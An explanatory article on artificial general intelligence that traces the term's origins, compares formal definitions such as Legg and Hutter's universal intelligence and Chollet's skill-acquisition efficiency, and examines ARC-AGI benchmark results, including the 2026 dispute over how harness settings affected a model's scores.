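# Artificial general intelligence: what the term means, how close AI systems are, and why developers race for it

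## What does artificial general intelligence mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers dispute the exact threshold and have no agreed test for whether a system has crossed it. Under most definitions, though, an AGI can handle a wide range of problems about as well as a person can, and can learn to solve new ones that its designers did not prepare it for.

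AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which is built for one task or a few. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess better than almost anyone alive but could do nothing else. Engineers would have had to write another program for it to play draughts, whereas Kasparov could have learned the rules in a few minutes. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the book that gave the field its name, Pennachin and Goertzel also counted programs for medical diagnosis, driving and algebra as narrow, however well they worked.

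Breadth and skill are separate scales, and people arguing about AGI often mix them up. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) were barely articulate but general. Two people can therefore agree on everything a system does and still disagree on whether it is an AGI, because one cares more about how many things it does and the other about how well it does them.

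### The founders' aim and the retreat from it

The goal of building machines with general intelligence is older than the term "artificial general intelligence". In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) suggested that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, working from the conjecture that a machine can, in principle, simulate every feature of intelligence. They wanted machines that could use language, form abstractions, solve problems then "reserved for humans" and improve themselves, and they thought one summer could bring a significant advance on at least one of these. They conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow, but thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the programs.

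Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the first AI researchers, made the best-known forecast of the period, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, dates it to 1960. He also doubts that Simon had anything like AGI in mind, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. That doubt seems only half right, because comparative advantage determines which jobs are worth leaving to people, and it can persist even when machines can do every job. Simon's caveat therefore weakens his forecast about employment much more than his forecast about what machines would be able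 to do.

Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, predicted in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Such confidence was common among the field's leaders but far from universal. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 survey of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists in which 27% expected machines with adult human-level intelligence within twenty years and 42% thought they would take more than fifty.

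By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had concluded that the problem was very hard. Methods that worked on carefully simplified problems failed on larger ones. The British government ended AI funding at all but two universities, and the US military's research agency cut its own. Researchers turned to "expert systems", programs that apply specialist knowledge to one kind of decision. One of these, R1, configured customers' computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation. It was clearly not a general intelligence, and its buyers did not want one, but by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

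Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, described the field's move from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", which are competent only within a particular area of expertise. He thought the field was about to return to general-purpose programs, and predicted that the new ones would use the specialised programs as tools, much as people do.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that countries able to automate their factories and armies completely would enter a very fast arms race, and he used the term for the software that would make this automation possible. He defined AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge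 and reason with it, and that are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. His examples included running a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. Such systems did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in the work.

A few years later Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel's working title was "Real AI". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he recalled knowing that this was too edgy, since narrow AI is also real AI. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz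 but used it anyway.

Sources give different dates for the exchange and the book. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel places the exchange in 2002 "or so" and the book in 2005. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, gives 2001 and 2007. Goertzel's date for the book, at least, is wrong. Springer, the publisher, lists the hardcover of *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) as published on 30 November 2006, with a 2007 copyright.

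The two coinages came with different ideas of AGI. Gubrud's AGI takes over people's work. The 2007 definition, which Burnell and colleagues quote, requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", the ability to solve complex problems in a variety of contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when its makers created it, with no mention of people. A very thoroughly prepared machine could do most of the work in Gubrud's mines and cockpits and still fail the learning requirement.

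Goertzel also had reservations about the word "general". He noted that no real system is totally general, because each will be better at some kinds of problems than others. But he liked that the word echoed the "g factor", psychologists' name for the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

For some years, only a small group at the edge of the field used the label. In the 2006 paper *Artificial Intelligence*, Wang complained that mainstream researchers worked on domain-specific problems instead of building general-purpose systems that adapt to their environment. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines got a reputation as "a nutcase".

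Companies took the term beyond technical papers. Legg went on to cofound DeepMind, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, and the company, now Google DeepMind, made general intelligence its goal. OpenAI put AGI at the centre of its Charter and defined it there by economically valuable work. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, dates the Charter to April 2018. By September 2026, when OpenAI suggested that its model Astra might qualify as AGI, the term had become a reason to invest trillions of dollars.

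### Strong AI, superintelligence and transformative AI

People often use three other terms as if they meant AGI.

"Strong AI", in the philosopher John Searle's sense, is the thesis that a computer running the right program would have a mind, and not just behave as though it had one. AGI usually refers to what a system can do, so a machine could meet every definition of AGI without having any inner experience, as Gubrud noted in 1997. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, however, used "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI. Goertzel avoided the phrase partly because Searle had already given it another meaning, and partly because he thought its opposite, "weak AI", was an insulting name for a chess player as strong as Deep Blue.

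A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all cognitive domains. The mathematician I. J. Good described one in 1965, calling it an "ultraintelligent machine". He suggested that it might come about because a machine good enough at design could design a better machine, which could then do the same. Gubrud gave a more mundane reason to expect that AI would not stay at human level for long. A machine as intelligent as a person would also never tire and would have direct access to databases and fast calculation, and its owners could copy it without first educating it for twenty years. These are arguments that AGI would lead to superintelligence, not that the two are the same, but everyday use has blurred the distinction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, complained to Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean a superhuman system or a conscious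 one.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Many narrow systems might together do that without any of them being general, while an AGI that was never used outside a laboratory might not.

### Models, agents, benchmarks and harnesses

Most current arguments about AGI concern the large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict text. A neural network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In training, software feeds the network a passage, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the numbers to make the right word more likely. After a vast number of repetitions, the network can write by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Developers now usually train it further to reason step by step, use tools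 and handle images. People call the most capable models at any given time frontier models. LLMs are hard to classify as narrow or general because next-word prediction is a single task, about as specialised as chess. Musser reports Agüera y Arcas's answer that predicting text well requires learning a great deal about the world it describes, so users can ask an LLM for an open-ended range of things. Much of the present dispute is about whether that breadth is enough for the "G" in AGI.

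An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools, without a person dictating each step. An LLM alone turns text into more text. If it can also open files and run programs, it can repair faulty software by working in a loop. It reads the code, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message, and tries something else until the tests pass. Agents matter to the debate because most human work looks more like this loop than like answering one question, and because a small mistake early in the loop can ruin everything after it.

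A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. The score means little by itself. If the questions and answers were already in the training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability, so Burnell and colleagues want private test questions and independent checks of the results. Claims about "human level" performance also require a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the machine. The choice of group matters because the same system could look far less impressive when compared with leading specialists.

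The harness is the software around a model that feeds it tasks, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. In the software-repair example, the model only writes a request to run the tests, and the harness runs them and returns the result. A better harness can raise a model's score without changing the model, so it is unclear what the score measures. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model with such a gain to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because they were handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and because a bare model's score would be a poor guide to the product that people use. The recommendation is sensible, but it means that "is this model an AGI?" is not quite the right question, since the answer may depend on software that somebody else wrote.

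### Three kinds of definition

In their introduction to a later collection on the foundations of the field, Wang and Goertzel treated the precise definition of AGI as something researchers still had to work out. Most candidate definitions now in use are of three kinds.

One kind of definition treats AGI as the ability to cope with unfamiliar tasks, so what a system already knows matters less than how well it does when that knowledge runs out. This is close to the 2007 book's emphasis on learning to solve new problems. A second kind is based on whether a system matches the human range of abilities. Burnell and colleagues take this approach, dividing cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, and comparing machines with people on each. A third kind, found in Simon, Gubrud and later OpenAI's Charter, is based on whether a system can do the jobs that people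 do. The three can lead to different conclusions about the same machine. For example, an agent trained extensively on software might write it well enough to do paid work, yet fail at a simple game whose rules nobody has explained to it.

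## Is general intelligence the ability to cope with unfamiliar tasks?

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, also helped to give the idea of coping with unfamiliar tasks its most exact form. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed the definitions that psychologists and AI researchers had proposed and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. ("Agent" here means anything that receives observations and chooses actions.) They then turned that sentence into an equation:

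Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which mathematicians treat as a rule for choosing the next action from everything the agent has observed so far.
- μ is an environment, described by a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Chess is one environment, and guessing the results of coin tosses is another.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
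- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. It halves with every extra bit of description.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's "universal intelligence".

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not give them all the same weight. They favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an IQ test should answer 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Under these weights, agents that prefer simple explanations do better on average.

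The equation gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue gets a low score because it plays chess extremely well but is useless at almost everything else, and chess has little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. A crude learner that records which actions have worked before would score higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. Legg and Hutter did not know how humans would score. They wondered whether some learning algorithms might compare quite well with the human brain, since much of it is specialised for human senses. Without a human score, the equation is incomplete as a definition of AGI, because its scale does not show where human level is.

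The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. At each step, AIXI considers every environment that fits its observations so far, weights each by its simplicity, calculates the future rewards of every possible course of action and takes the best one. No computer can run it. Calculating K requires finding the shortest program that produces a given output, but some of the shorter candidates may run forever, and no general procedure can tell which will stop. Υ can't be calculated exactly for the same reason. Legg and Hutter replied that they had proposed a definition rather than a test, and suggested estimating an agent's score by trying it on a random sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) pursued this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition was not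 straightforward.

### The ranking depends on the description language

Even if Υ could be calculated perfectly, an agent that can do only one thing could score higher than a more general one. Suppose there are only three environments, with shortest descriptions of one, two and three bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A scores 1 in the first environment and 0 in the others, for a total of 0.5. Agent B scores 0.5 in all three, for a total of 0.4375, so A counts as more intelligent.

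In another programming language, the third of these environments could take one bit to describe and the first could take three. Their weights would swap, so A's total would fall to 0.125 while B's stayed at 0.4375. B would then be well ahead, although neither agent had changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could change in this way. Switching to another reference machine provably changes any K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. A few extra bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of very long strings, but they matter more here because each environment's weight depends exponentially on K. The swap in the example changed no environment's K by more than two bits, yet it changed the weight of two environments by a factor of four. A ten-bit change would alter a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter expected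 the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that the reference machine was simple.

Eight years later Hutter was much less optimistic. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) took an arbitrary behaviour, such as always pressing the left button, and constructed weights that make AIXI stick to it. These weights strongly favour an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps pressing left, but never gives another reward once it presses anything else. Unless AIXI already expects very little reward from pressing left, it never tries another button, so it never finds out whether doing so would really end its rewards. It can then score close to the minimum under a different choice of weights. Conversely, any behaviour that a computer can carry out, however stupid, scores close to the maximum under some choice of weights. They concluded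 that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

These weights are contrived, and no one would use them to compare real systems. Yet insisting on a sensible reference machine, for example by requiring a short translation into some standard one, only moves the choice to the standard machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. Some critics also reject the reason for favouring simple environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but not the appeal to Occam's razor. The equation is probably best understood as a precise account of what "general" could mean that leaves open the most contentious part, how much each task matters.

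### Is every claim of AGI relative to a choice of tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, extends this kind of complaint to all definitions, arguing that AGI is never a property of a system alone. On this view, anyone who calls a system an AGI must also state the set of tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them, and how much computing power and time the system may use. Majumdar considers claims that leave out these details undefined rather than false. The paper sets out nine requirements, including success on most of the tasks, quick adaptation to each, and benefit from earlier experience. Majumdar concludes that tiny changes in the mix of tasks can turn an AGI into a non-AGI, that no program can certify that a system is an AGI, and that forecasting a date for AGI's arrival is a "category error".

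The proof that AGI is relative puts all the weight on a task the system can do, so that it qualifies, and then on a task it cannot do, so that it fails. This works for agent A in the example above but not for agent B. Majumdar also proves that, for a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest possible average over all mixes is its score on its worst task. B's worst score is 0.5, so B passes on every mix if the pass mark is 0.5 or lower. The theorem shows only that a definition of AGI independent of the mix would be very demanding, not, as Majumdar infers, that no pass mark can provide one. The system would have to be competent at everything on the list, and people would fail too if the list were long enough.

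Majumdar's theorem does not support the abstract's claim that an "arbitrarily small" change in the weight given to tasks can disqualify a system. Suppose a definition allows a system to fail 5% of its tasks, and the system fails 1%. Disqualifying it requires moving about 4% of the total weight onto tasks it fails. The theorem as stated needs an even larger shift, of more than the full 5%. An arbitrarily small change could disqualify only a system already at the limit, which is true of any pass mark.

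The argument about certification relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. For example, no program can perfectly detect which programs will ever print the word "hello". Software companies instead test the particular program they want to sell. Rice's theorem also concerns programs with unlimited running time, whereas Majumdar's systems have fixed budgets. If the list of tasks is finite, one could in principle run the system on every task and check the results.

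It is still reasonable to ask anyone who calls a system general to say what range of tasks they mean. Forecasters can do this by naming the tasks, so predicting a date for AGI need not be a category error. But naming the tasks creates a problem, because developers can then train their systems on those tasks or very similar ones.

### Chollet's alternative: learning efficiently

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, started from this difficulty when he defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A developer who knows what a test contains can get a high score by building the solutions into the system or by giving it enormous amounts of practice. Skill is therefore poor evidence of intelligence unless we also know how the system acquired it. If two people play chess equally well, one after fifty games and the other after five thousand, most of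 us would say the first has more talent for it.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His definition accounts for the scope of tasks, the system's priors (what it knew at the outset), its experience (how much practice it has had) and the tasks' "generalization difficulty" (roughly how much they differ from anything it has met before). ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs his benchmarks, similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Unlike Legg and Hutter's scale, this definition includes a threshold for human-level intelligence.

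Priors matter because knowledge can easily beat general ability on a familiar task. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that AIXI would be a dangerous driver because it would start with no knowledge of roads. Google's self-driving system drove well because of what its engineers had built into it, but it would be hopeless in environments unrelated to driving. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a largely sympathetic dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that learning efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it.

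To measure this ability, Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after". The solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other, then use it to draw the "after" for a new "before" grid. In one puzzle, the "before" grids contain green outlines, and in the "after" grids every area that an outline completely encloses has turned yellow. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. Each has a different rule, so practice on some of them should be of limited help with the rest.

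ARC-AGI-2 kept this format but used puzzles that were harder to solve with large amounts of computing power, which is how AI systems had beaten the first version. Scores still rose quickly. In May 2025 OpenAI's model o3 scored 3.0%. The best entry in the 2025 ARC Prize competition reached 24% on a private set of puzzles, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), and in September 2026 OpenAI's own table of results listed 95.0% for its model GPT-6 Astra. But accuracy does not measure efficiency, which is part of Chollet's definition. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks, found systems with similar accuracy that differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

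### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes this as the first major change of format since 2019, from static to interactive reasoning. Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid and has several levels. The player receives no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels combine what the player has learned in harder ways. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper on AI systems that learn such games, the benchmark has 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones that ARC Prize uses for its own tests of models, and 55 private ones for its competition.

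The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes one of the games, cd82. The player must reproduce a picture shown in the corner, using one control that rotates a container and another that pours paint. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the rotation by its fourth move and the pouring by its sixth, but it never worked out from these that it had to line up the container before pouring. In another game, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 concluded that it was probably playing the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves on that theory.

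Finishing a game is not enough for a high score. ARC Prize compares the number of actions the system took on each level with a human baseline and squares the ratio:

score for a level = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight than earlier ones. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can think for as long as it likes before each one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, calls this an "opinionated decision". An intelligent system might use data, time, computing power and risk sparingly, and the foundation reduced these resources to a single number that it could measure in both people and machines.

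To set the human baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the baseline for a level as the median number of actions among the players who completed it. This is more lenient than the rule at the launch, when The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. The change may explain why the launch scores differ between sources. The Decoder gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 0.25%, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.37%, while the foundation's revised paper gives Opus 4.6 0.50%, the best of any model at the release. Every frontier model scored below 1% in both sources.

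To score 100% on this scale, a system must match the median successful player on every level. At least at launch, beating that baseline on one level could not make up for a poor result on another. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, but this does not mean that a typical person would score 100%, because half of the successful players are slower than the median by definition and some people do not finish. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs of the public games that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but its figure is more plausible than the claim in Alberto's newsletter commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans "reliably" score above 90%.

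### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

Progress was slow at first. According to Alberto, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%, before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the summer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then raised the record to 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the same set of games, depending on the harness.

The dispute over harnesses began with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was puzzled that a model that could solve open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games, so it looked at how ARC Prize had run the model. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see a record of its moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest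 part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. "Retained reasoning" keeps the earlier thinking, and "compaction" summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the scores are not comparable because OpenAI used the public games, while Opus 5's score was for the semi-private ones. Even with the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games than on the semi-private ones.

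ARC Prize responded by testing Astra with two harnesses and publishing both sets of results. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model keep only the notes it writes down. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction. Users can set how much reasoning OpenAI's models do, and the table shows the scores ARC Prize reported for Astra on the semi-private games at each setting.

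| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly matters with the adapter, but without it, more reasoning mostly helps. The exception is Astra, which did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model with no hidden reasoning puts more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

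The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises that Astra with reasoning switched off in the adapter beat Astra at full effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. It also corrects a widespread comparison, repeated in its own launch coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%. But the headline goes too far, because GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had much the same two settings in OpenAI's experiment and still reached only 38.3%, on what seem to be the easier games. A good harness let Astra show what it could do, but the harness alone does not explain the 99.9%.

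### Which score should count?

Under the rule Chollet set out in reply to OpenAI in July, testers may not use a harness built for the benchmark or one that contains knowledge of its format. They may use general settings available to every customer, as long as they report the settings and the cost. He granted that this creates a "parity issue" when companies' products offer different features.

An experiment from the launch, run by ARC Prize and Duke University, shows why the rule exists. Claude Opus 4.6, using a handmade harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's developers knew and 0% on one they did not. The developers had done the learning, and the model could not do the same for the unfamiliar game. The Provider Adapter contains no information about any game, so Astra still had to learn each one itself.

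Fairness is another reason to let a model keep its train of thought between moves. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember their earlier thinking, so a model that loses its own has a handicap that no person had. Burnell and colleagues' argument for testing the whole system, not just the bare model, also applies here.

The main argument for the Standard harness is that it gives all models the same conditions, so their scores can be compared. Anyone can also read the notes it preserves, unlike the reasoning state that the adapter passes along. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, presumably because a generally intelligent system could learn to write itself adequate notes. That seems a fair expectation, but it tests note-taking as well as learning. The 99.9% is the better measure of how well Astra copes with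 an unfamiliar game, while the 62.7% is the better basis for comparing it with other models. However, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that an important rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had no published result when Astra launched. If OpenAI's estimate for the average tester is roughly right, both of Astra's scores are above it.

Astra's efficiency also surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even once they could finish the games. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In a statement that OpenAI published, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Frontier models now tend either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as a person.

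### Why a near-perfect score does not prove AGI

When ARC Prize released the benchmark, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, and Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* treated the benchmark as an alarm that would go off when AGI arrived. The foundation says it made clear from the start that saturating the benchmark would not prove that a system was an AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is one. Higher scores can be progress towards AGI without proving that a system has reached it, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, while much of what people cope with in life has none of those properties.

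A more awkward problem is that Chollet's own definition requires testers to account for a system's prior knowledge and experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the moves a system makes in the new game. Two models that made the same moves would get the same score, even if one had practised on thousands of similar games in training and the other had never met anything like them. Keeping most of the games secret stops a model from memorising them, but not from becoming expert at games of that kind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects similarly that the whole approach may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

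The score also leaves out computation. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it played each of the 55 games once. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, and estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Astra therefore learns from fewer moves than a typical successful player, but at a higher cost. That may change soon, since AI prices tend to fall, and it seems odd to deny that a system is intelligent because it is expensive. But anyone who defines intelligence as efficiency has to say which resource should count, because on this benchmark the ranking of people and Astra depends on that choice.

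Low scores can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on ARC-AGI-3 partly because the harness kept erasing what the model had worked out. Between March and July, commentators had understandably concluded from the benchmark that frontier models could not learn an unfamiliar game. The same erasure may have caused some of the errors that ARC Prize diagnosed in earlier models, but nobody seems to have rerun those models to find out.

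ARC Prize says the whole series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. By that approach, AGI will have arrived when the foundation can no longer devise tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, which no single benchmark can establish. ARC Prize had not released a fourth version by early December 2026, but it says it is exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Most people would find neither easy, so if the next benchmark tests them, it will no longer follow the rule behind the first three, "easy for humans, hard for AI", perhaps because tasks that fit it have become difficult to find.

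## How does AI's range of abilities compare with a person's?

Playing unfamiliar games well is only a small part of what people can do. They also hold conversations, recognise faces, remember what happened yesterday and notice when they need help. Many researchers think a system should match people across this whole range before anyone calls it an AGI, so they have listed the main human abilities and compared machines with people on each. They find a jagged profile, meaning abilities far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. They agree much more about this profile than about how to use it to decide whether a system is an AGI.

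### The Levels of AGI

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, introduced the "Levels of AGI", which replace the single threshold for AGI with five levels of performance. A system can reach each level as either a narrow or a general system.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
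| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly (grammar checking), DALL-E 2 (images) | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None |

The percentiles include only adults who have the relevant skill, so graders would compare a system's English writing with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system earns a level by performing at that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the best chatbots "Emerging AGI" because they thought the chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks,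 such as mathematics and getting facts right.

That label is easy to misread as a claim that AGI had begun to arrive. Morris and colleagues thought that most earlier definitions of AGI best matched Competent AGI, a level no public system had reached. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" in this sense, and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". OpenAI's Charter sets a higher bar by requiring systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a definition Morris and colleagues placed at the Exceptional level.

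The Charter also requires AGI to be highly autonomous, but in the Levels, Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from a person doing everything to an AI agent working alone. More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but their owners can decide against it. A system that only gave advice could therefore still be an AGI under the Levels.

Nobody can apply the Levels strictly, because they come without a test. Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks count or what share a system must pass, only that the share would probably be very high but below 100%. They also left open whether some tasks should be compulsory. If none are, a system could count as Competent while failing completely at a few important things. The performance scale also has a gap. A system that writes better than 40% of skilled writers is far better than an unskilled person but not yet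 Competent.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) raised another problem, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises as treating generality as binary, so that a system is either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead proposed five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. These levels would better describe a system between narrow and general, but someone would still have to list the tasks.

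### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives such a list. It defines AGI as an AI system that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. The paper's 33 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' best-supported account of how human mental abilities fit together. Over more than a century, researchers have given people large numbers of mental tests and worked out which scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory arranges the results in three layers, with general ability at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow ones, such as mentally rotating a shape, at the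 bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow this scheme. Hendrycks's team adapted ten of the broad abilities for machines and made each worth 10% of the total score, so 10% in the table below is full marks for that ability.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
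| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, working out what others believe | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
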